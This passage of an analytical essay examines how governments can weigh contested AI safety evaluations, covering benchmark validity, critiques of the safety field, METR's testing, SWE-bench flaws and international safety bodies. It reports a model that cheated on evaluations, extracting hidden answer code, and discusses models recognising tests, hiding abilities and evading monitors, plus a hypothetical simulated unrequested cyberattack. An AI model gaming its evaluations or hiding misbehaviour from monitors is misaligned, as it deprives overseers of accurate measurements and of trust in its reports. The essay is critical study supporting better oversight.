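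Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often skip the second level and go straight from a loose idea to an instrument, which makes it hard to judge a test's construct validity (how well it measures what it is said to measure). They recommend checking whether its scores agree with other tests of the same property, differ from tests of different properties, and predict what they ought to predict. Some mathematics tests have done badly on such checks because models' scores depended on how often particular numbers appeared in their training data. In other cases, results depend on the definition in ways that go unnoticed. Whether a model "repeats its training data" depends partly on whether a copied passage has to be 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and people use such results in arguments about copyright.

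This critique is selective because critics have to make it against one test at a time. The minister could ask what the testers counted as dangerous help. The warning would lose most of its weight if they counted any answer that named an ingredient, since a chemistry textbook would fail too, but very little if they counted only answers that trained chemists judged usable. Poor construct validity can also hide a danger, for example if the testers asked questions only in English and the model gives dangerous help more often in other languages.

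Writing the definition down separately also has the political advantage of giving citizens the kind of say Wynne wanted for them, because people who cannot read code can still argue about what should count as demeaning. Wallach and colleagues give an example from their own work of a definition that left out the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is more concerned with who checks the results. Safety researchers often have to show that a system will not do something, even when an adversary provokes it. Navaie argues that this requires stronger evidence than showing that a system can do something, which is what most AI researchers try to do. In a pilot study, he read ten papers on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to keep the aims of highly capable systems compatible with human values.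 Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of alignment papers that could cite such a check might be as high as 28 per cent.

The minister should give the chemical weapons warning less weight if it came from a single unreplicated test than if a second team had confirmed it. The same applies to a single unreplicated test that found the model harmless, though a company that wants to release the model is less likely to point that out.

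### Whose harms and whose knowledge

Silva and Oduro ask whom AI safety research is trying to protect. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on AI safety, narrowly defined, rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. General references to harmful content or catastrophe did not count. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Catastrophic risk was also a rare topic, with only 28 papers dealing mainly with biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception or methods of controlling untrustworthy systems.

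Silva and Oduro found little research on social bias under safety partly because they had assigned most of it to ethics. They acknowledge this problem and offer a measure that does not depend on how they sorted the papers. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. This is better evidence that researchers keep the two subjects apart, though most of the 254 would presumably already count as safety research on the simple account that Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin with.

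This seems well supported as a complaint about what the field studies. It does not undermine the chemical weapons warning, because findings can be correct even when the choice of subject is biased. Max Scheler made much the same distinction.

Some of the research that Silva and Oduro cite does bear on particular findings. Several teams found that toxic-language filters and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. If a developer tells the minister that such a filter makes a model safer, she has a reason to ask for whom it is safer, and to discount the claim until she gets an answer.

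Silva and Oduro also follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the AI safety movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics, and they say that the neglect of racism is therefore no accident. This history might explain the neglect, but it counts against the chemical weapons test only if someone can find a eugenic assumption in the test and show how it affected the result.

In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) ask whose knowledge counts. They draw on feminist standpoint theory, which holds that people in marginalised positions can see things about power and knowledge that others tend to miss. Over six months the three, all graduate students in AI or related fields, recorded 16 hours of discussion about their own experiences and turned the discussions into three short narratives. In one, an assignment in an introductory course has them delete people with unusual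 medical records from a dataset before predicting insurance risk, and they realise that they belong to the groups they are deleting. The assignment includes a prompt to reflect on this, then continues with the smaller dataset.

Three people's recollections cannot show how common such lessons are, and the paper is about computational AI research in general, not only safety. But any researcher, whether or not she shares the students' background, can check the effect of the deletion by fitting the model with and without the deleted people and comparing its errors for both groups. The students knew from experience where to look, much as the Cumbrian farmers knew from experience where their sheep grazed. Raman and colleagues object only to simplification that removes details relevant to the purpose, so their critique is selective too. Leaving out unusual users would count against a safety finding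 if the system turned out to fail for them.

### What the sceptics have not read

The tenet of symmetry requires the same curiosity about people who think that AI risk is exaggerated. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He received 111 responses (about 10 per cent). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only about 9 per cent worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from seven people.

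Field asked how well respondents knew certain ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements, which he based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. He found that 63 per cent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue similar sub-goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. They had either never heard of it or done no more than hear of it. (The abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

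People who knew the idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the term, 15 per cent thought people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises.

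However, Ahmed and colleagues would predict the same correlations. If people pick up the vocabulary and the worry together when they join a community, those who know the words will be more worried, whether or not the arguments are good. Worried people may also read more about what worries them. Some respondents also seem to have accepted the idea without knowing its name, since 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

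Field's survey included a small experiment that could have helped test whether people were sceptical because they did not know the arguments. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Two were warnings about advanced AI, one was a warning about dangerous technologies more broadly, and one was an ordinary news article. If ignorance explained the scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds, but Field found no significant effect. However, the passages were short and only 87 people continued past this stage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

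In Field's data, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could also say that people fear AI because they do not know how it works. The evidence for this is about as weak as the evidence for his own suggestion.

### What would tell a bad cause from a harmless one

Critics attribute concern about AI to money and social circles, while Field attributes the lack of concern to gaps in people's reading. Both may be right about the causes. But by the likelihood-ratio test, a cause discredits a belief only if it would have been about as likely to produce the belief if the belief were false.

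If the community's beliefs depended on grants, the collapse of the FTX fund, a major donor, should have weakened them, yet Ahmed and colleagues report that the community is "still going strong". This is some evidence against the crudest version of the charge, but it is weak because other funders remained and people rarely abandon beliefs they have built a career on in the year that a grant ends.

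A better study would give sceptics and worriers the best case for the other side, then record who changes their mind and whether they still hold the new view a year later. If only the worriers' arguments persuaded well-informed outsiders, it would look as though the community had spread its concern by giving people reasons. The community also makes many forecasts, and somebody could score those about the next year's AI systems against the forecasts of sceptics with equal technical knowledge. If the community's forecasts were no more accurate, its confidence about more distant events would look more like a product of social influence. A good short-term record would be a reason to listen to its warnings about extinction, though it would not prove them right.

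The critics have institutions too. Ahmed began the project with colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, and later moved to a centre on race and digital justice in Los Angeles. The paper appeared in a special issue about power over public debate on AI, which its editors discussed with her in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The podcast Computer Says Maybe introduced an interview with her by describing AI safety as a community propped up by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency". A safety researcher could say much the same about the critics' journals, university centres and friendly podcasts, but that would show just as little about whether the critics are wrong.

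We can assess a critique by asking whether the critic's method would have revealed that she was mistaken. Ahmed and colleagues ask how the community "is developed and maintained", which assumes that one exists. That assumption is reasonable in a descriptive study, but it makes the study a poor test of whether these people form a single community.

Silva and Oduro did better, because they said which results would contradict each of their expectations. For example, a rise in race-focused papers at the mainstream conferences alongside the growth in safety research would have counted against them. They also had a second language model repeat the classification on samples. One of them reviewed the disagreements by hand and sided with the original labels in 73 per cent of cases. An outsider would have been a better judge, since both authors had a view about the answer and a fellowship from Black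 in AI Safety & Ethics supported the work.

Most of Wallach's co-authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI systems. Such a company might want either lenient tests or reliable ones, so the minister can infer little from the affiliation alone. It matters more that the researchers do not compare tests built with their framework against tests built without it. By their own standard of predictive validity, they still have to show that the framework produces better measurements.

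Navaie's pilot fails the test he applies to others, because he coded all ten papers himself and nobody has independently verified the result. He acknowledges this and has registered a larger study with an outside second coder, as he would want an alignment researcher to do.

### How researchers in the field respond

Some of the replies are not very informative. When someone posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed's paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, one reader said that the main point was hard to find. Of the other two comments, one explained that the poster had not written the paper and the other suggested a formatting change. It would be unfair to judge a field by one thread, but critics clearly need more than a place to post their criticism if they are to get a useful response.

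In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) got fuller answers by surveying 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewing 17, whom they recruited mainly through a conference that both groups attend. They asked about research on human subjects, such as interviews, surveys and experiments on how AI affects people. About a third of those surveyed had a technical background, and the rest worked on social, legal or philosophical questions.

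Respondents generally agreed that such research is valuable. The technical researchers tended to value it less and to work less often with people from other disciplines, which fits the critics' claim that the field prefers tests on models. But several technical researchers interviewed also complained that common tests do not capture what harm to people means in practice, and one interviewee mocked the field's "obsession with a single metric". This complaint about construct validity therefore does not come only from social scientists who want to be consulted more.

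Bo and colleagues also found a practical cause for the shortage of research with human participants: people said that, above all, they lacked time, money and access to participants. Silva and Oduro had found studies of people in about 1 per cent of safety papers, compared with 10 per cent of ethics papers, and took this as a sign of what the safety field accepts as evidence. Cost is probably part of the explanation, though ethics researchers also have to pay for their studies.

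Bo and colleagues did not pay their interviewees, and they note that those who volunteered were probably already interested in human research. The team also has expertise in such research and recommends more of it, as a sociologist of science would have predicted. But they also give an example that does not depend on anyone's opinion of them. Engineers built tools to explain AI systems' decisions, assuming that people who understood a system would work with it better. Experiments later found that explanations could make people rely on a system too much and reach worse decisions. A minister who had accepted such explanations as a safeguard would have good reason to reconsider, whoever had paid for the tools or the experiments.

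## How AI safety bodies can claim authority when evaluations are disputed

### One model, three numbers

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation gave three estimates of the model's time horizon, and the largest was more than twenty times the smallest. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a programmer two hours.

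The estimates differed because GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and the evaluators had to decide how to score the cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The evaluators detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model they had tested with the same software.

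| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

How evaluators score cheating can change a model's horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its horizon is below 20 hours. If the evaluators discard the four attempts, its success rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent, and its horizon is about 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, its success rate is 70 per cent and its horizon is above 20 hours.

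METR said none of its three numbers was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the test to a scale on which someone weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. The comparison is fair for the largest number, which is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure, but the three methods also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how much the model gets done within the rules, while counting it as success shows how often it gets past the checks by any means. Discarding the attempts in which it cheated would show how well it does without cheating, but only if it cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved.

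Barnes and Bloor would recognise METR's need for a convention, because the words "completes the task" do not settle whether stealing the answer counts. The truth of the statement "if cheating counts as failure, METR's data give an estimate of 11.3 hours" does not depend on which convention someone prefers, even if, as a relativist might conclude, the horizon itself is 11.3 hours for some people and 270 for others. Someone who prefers another convention can accept the statement, and can also show that it is false if METR has miscounted.

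What an adviser may infer from the estimates depends on the decision. Suppose a minister plans to require extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above four hours. All three estimates exceed four hours, and so do the lower ends of both intervals, so she does not need to choose a convention. This assumes METR caught most of the cheating, since undetected cheating would make even the lowest estimate too high. If her limit were 50 hours, the answer would depend on the convention, and her adviser should tell her that the test cannot settle whether the model exceeds the limit.

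METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR could therefore disown the three numbers without contradicting its conclusion, but a minister who accepts that conclusion is partly, if indirectly, trusting OpenAI. The trend is also weak evidence about any model that might depart from it.

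METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and endorsed that estimate. Its refusal to endorse an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol makes the earlier one a little more credible, because it shows that METR does not endorse every number its software produces.

### OpenAI audits a test of its own models

METR had no model of its own in the test, but OpenAI did when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies use to compare their models. In each problem, a model receives a real piece of software and a description of a fault. It writes a repair, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI had assembled the set in 2024 by asking engineers to remove bad problems from an older collection.

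In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the benchmark still contained many flawed problems. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. One hidden test, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked, including its own GPT-5.2, had memorised details of some problems or their official solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same.

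OpenAI had an interest in this result. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and a faulty test would give a company an explanation for its models' lack of progress. The choice of problems also favoured the finding. The engineers reviewed problems that a model often failed, so they were likely to find tests that reject good repairs but would mostly miss tests that accept bad ones. The figure of 59.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence about the other 362 problems. Even if all of those were sound, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now carries the label "Flawed".

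On the other hand, OpenAI was criticising a problem set it had built, and it reported that its own model had memorised answers. It also published examples that anyone can check, for instance by searching the problem description for `get_annotation` and seeing that it isn't there. Readers can therefore confirm the kind of fault themselves, though they have to trust OpenAI's count of the total.

Tests that reject good repairs make models look weaker than they are, and memorised answers make them look stronger, so someone who hears only that the test is flawed does not know whether to raise or lower her opinion of the models. OpenAI uses such tests in deciding whether to release a model, so a test that understates a dangerous ability could lead it to release a model it should have held back.

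OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30 per cent of that test's tasks were broken too. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out that another company, Scale AI, had developed the test, and that the news came as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. This time OpenAI's human reviewers also found tests that were too lax. In 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the tests could pass an incomplete repair, which can inflate models' scores. Retracting its own advice within five months is a good example of what Longino calls uptake, though it left programmers without an agreed test.

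### The International AI Safety Report

Most governments learn about AI safety evaluations from bodies that summarise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the second in a series that began after governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than thirty people wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed a draft, as did senior academics, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept. The report makes no policy recommendations.

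Bengio and colleagues concede that evidence of AI risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They also say that safety tests before release have become harder to conduct reliably, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. They still assert that AI systems have become more capable and that attackers use them in real cyberattacks. They add that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

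These claims are consistent because a model that recognises a test can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one it lacks. Doubts about testing therefore weaken a finding of no danger more than a finding of danger. Memorised answers are an exception, as SWE-bench shows. The claim about biological weapons is also carefully limited to what the companies could not rule out, and does not imply that a novice has succeeded. Bengio's statement in the foreword that this is the "most rigorous assessment" available is harder to support. He mentions the number of contributors, which is evidence of wide consultation but not of accuracy.

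A UK government procedures document requires the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. This is close to the plural advice that Felt and colleagues recommended to European committees, and it would let a minister see which warnings depend on a disputed assumption.

Refusing to recommend policies separates findings from decisions, but Bengio and colleagues still had to choose their topics. They narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition had covered. Wynne would say this choice already favours some people's concerns over others'. They announce the choice and refer readers to the UN panel for the wider subject, which is probably the best a report of limited length can do.

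### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat, also tests models. It is part of the British government but is not a regulator. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and it cannot block their release. It publishes results and some of its methods, including the software it uses for many of its tests, so other researchers can repeat part of its work on models they can access.

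An AI safety body with access to a company's models can run tests that outsiders cannot. Suppose a company lets it test an old model and a new one with their cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the new model completes an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for the old model.

By stating these conditions, the institute would concede that the result does not show how often the released model, with its safeguards on, would attack anyone. It could still say that the new model attacked five times as often under these conditions. The comparison can hold even when the conditions are open to considerable doubt, just as a scale that reads five pounds too high can still show which of two parcels is heavier. It would be less reliable if one model were better at recognising the simulation. That model might attack more often if it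 identified the scenario as unreal, or less often if it identified it as a possible test.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, includes the institute among six arrangements for governing AI. He argues that disclosure can remedy the secrecy around simple systems, such as scoring tools some American courts use in sentencing, but loses its force when a system games its own evaluation. Rost rated all six cases himself, and he says his sample cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions. The METR case gives him some support, since GPT-5.6 Sol did game its evaluation. But METR had access to the model's unedited chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and caught a good deal of the cheating, so disclosure still seems useful.

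The institute's weak point is that it depends on companies' goodwill. A company that disliked one report could be slower to hand over its next model, and the institute's staff know this. The minister should ask whether any company has refused or delayed access, and the institute should publish the answer.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed forty experts to it for three years. Their task is to document where scientists agree and disagree about non-military AI, and their work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Their first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared on 1 July, about three months after they first met. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

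The panel concedes that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests, and that models may memorise answers or recognise that they are being tested. It cannot yet draw confident conclusions about employment, or about how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. It still asserts that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure them.

The panel has some evidence that AI models have outgrown a test, even if it cannot measure by how much, just as people can see that a river has risen above the top of a gauge without knowing how deep it is. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, the best models went from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent, which leaves little room for the test to show further progress. A sceptic can ask how much of the rise came from memorised answers, a problem the panel raises but does not quantify.

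Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, that the panel warns against developers' self-assessment but then relies on evidence from developers and those close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. They seem right, and the panel could partly fix the problem by stating next to each figure who produced it and who has checked it.

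They also object that the panel plays down its disagreements. Its members declare a "broad consensus" and add that none of them has to endorse every point, but readers cannot tell which points anyone rejected. Readers were equally unable to tell what Isabelle Stengers rejected when she declined to endorse the report of Wynne's European group. The omission matters more for the panel because its mandate includes recording disagreement.

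Tucker and colleagues want every member to declare their interests and the panel to disclose the size and conditions of each donation. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of improper influence. They disclose that Dignum sat on the body that recommended creating the panel, and the outlet that published them discloses its own funding from Omidyar.

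The panel does not quite keep its promise to avoid prescription. It calls for proactive investment in neglected languages and describes a UN-based forum as "one promising option" for talks between companies, governments and scientists. As a UN body, the panel may be inclined to favour that option. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, went further at the launch and told governments, "Do not wait," according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). He may urge this as a political leader, but the panel's findings alone do not establish that governments should not wait. In a press statement from the United Nations (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, called some of its findings on inequality "independently verified". "Independently reviewed" would have been more accurate, because the panel's job was to synthesise existing research.

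The panel and the Safety Report are also not fully independent of each other. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, at least two of the Safety Report's senior advisers sit on the panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report. This overlap fits Ahmed and colleagues' description of AI safety as a close community. A minister who hears the same warning from both should look for the study they both rely on.

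### A code for researchers

Navaie's pilot study found no independent checks in ten alignment papers. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research, with a rubric for scoring papers and seven measures to stop people gaming the scores. A four-level disclosure ladder lets researchers keep dangerous or confidential details from the public but still lets suitable reviewers inspect them. Navaie wants safety claims to require stronger evidence the more severe and permanent the harm would be if they were wrong.

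The code is meant to make claims open to checking, and he is clear that it cannot certify a system as safe. He tried the rubric on eight papers and reports a kappa of 0.79, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that people can apply the rubric consistently, but it does not show that high-scoring papers are right more often. A later study could check whether other teams reproduce the results of high-scoring papers more often than those of low-scoring ones.

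Honest researchers would also be at a disadvantage if only they adopted the code, because their papers would list faults that their rivals' papers left out. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem. Journals and funders could solve it by requiring the same disclosures from everyone, and a minister could help by giving no credit to safety claims that lack them.

### Outside testers and the right to publish

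Third-party evaluation is meant to provide an independent check. However, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it understood this review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

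How much such a right matters depends on how a developer uses it. Suppose an evaluator writes a reassuring report on 90 per cent of harmless models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones, and an alarming report on the rest. A published reassurance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in favour of the model being harmless. If the developer blocks half the alarming reports outright, this ratio stays the same, because every reassuring report still appears. But the developer is then blocking reports on 40 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of harmless ones, so a missing report is a strong sign of danger to anyone who knows an evaluation took place.

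Letting a developer edit reports is worse than letting it block them. If the developer can trim half the alarming reports to read as reassuring, 95 per cent of harmless models and 60 per cent of dangerous ones receive a reassuring report, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6. METR's assurance about its conclusions and tone is therefore more useful to a reader than the general statement that it is independent. Governments could also ask companies to announce each outside evaluation before it starts, so that people would notice a missing report.

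### Embedded evaluators and auditors

METR describes a problem that better publication rules would not solve. It found the overt cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since they might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is consistent, even though it sounds like a theory that no result could count against. If catching misbehaviour is evidence that the monitoring works, then catching none has to be weaker evidence that it works. A clean record could come from a well-behaved model or from one that hides its misbehaviour well. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot tell these apart, and that doing so would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

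In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. By 7 October the commitments were less than a month old, too recent to judge by results.

Embedded evaluators could watch training and internal use as well as the finished model. They might also come to see the company's problems the way its staff do, as might happen to an STS researcher who spends a year in a ministry. Their authority will depend on who chooses and pays them, what they may inspect, and whether they can publish an alarming finding if the company objects, all terms that a minister can ask to see. Even with full access, evaluators who cannot publish their findings may improve the company's decisions but cannot give outsiders much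 reason to trust those decisions.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but those procedures may be bad. An auditor who confirmed in 2025 that a company had run SWE-bench Verified correctly would have been right, but would have missed the flaws that OpenAI found in the test a few months later. Auditors therefore need a mandate to question the tests themselves as well as check that companies follow their procedures.

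### What a body can consistently say

Suppose the AI safety group that warned the minister about chemical weapons wants to tell her everything she needs to know. It could write that trained chemists judged 30 of the model's 200 answers usable, or 45 if it includes answers that only one of two chemists accepted. It could add that it tested the model only in English and with the safeguards switched off, so the figure for the public version may be lower. The two totals differ because they use different conventions for counting answers on which the chemists disagreed, and the minister can see whether her decision depends on that choice.

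The group can criticise other people's tests in the same letter. If the developer's own test found no danger, the group might point out that the developer counted every refusal as proof that the model lacked the knowledge, and list ten questions that the model refused at first but answered when asked again. This specific fault biases the test towards finding no danger, which gives the minister a reason to discount the developer's reassurance. The group can point it out without making any claim about experts in general.

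The minister should not have to take the group's claims on trust. Some of the questions are too dangerous to publish, but the group could show them to a chemist she chooses and let a second team repeat the test. It should also report what outside reviewers found in its work. If a reviewer found twelve questions whose answers were in an ordinary textbook, the group should say so, remove them and give the new total. Since the group asks for the developer's error rate, it has to keep a record of its own warnings, including the ones that were wrong.

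Finally, if the group thinks the developer should delay the release, it can say so as long as it separates this recommendation from its finding. For example, it could say that it considers releasing a dangerous model nine times as bad as delaying a harmless one, so it would delay whenever the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The minister may accept the chemists' count but choose a different ratio.

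### Could candour be used to delay action?

One objection is that admitting doubts helps people who want governments to do nothing. A company's lobbyist could quote METR's three numbers, or the twelve bad questions, and tell the minister to wait until the experts agree. The tobacco industry and Frank Luntz used scientific uncertainty similarly. The lobbyist's client admits no doubts, so the safety body may look weaker for being more honest.

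Hiding the faults would be a poor defence, because the company has the money and the motive to find them. Once it did, the minister would have reason to distrust the group's other findings. More importantly, doubt about a warning is not by itself a reason to wait. Suppose the minister first put the probability that the model was dangerous at 0.2, and the group's test, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raised it to 0.43. The lobbyist then shows that the ratio should have been only 1.5. The probability falls to 0.27, which is still well above a threshold of 0.1 for acting. To change the decision, he would need evidence that the model is safe, or an argument for a higher threshold, which he would have to make in public.

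If the threshold were 0.3, the same correction would rightly change the decision. Bengio and colleagues point out that acting too early can entrench policies that do not work, so a body that concealed its doubts to secure quick action would sometimes secure the wrong action. A body that discloses its doubts can make them harder to exploit by stating beside each one which decisions it affects, what would resolve it and how long that would take. Some officials will still use the doubts as an excuse for delay, but they will have to explain why they are waiting for a result that the body has already said would not change what they ought to do.
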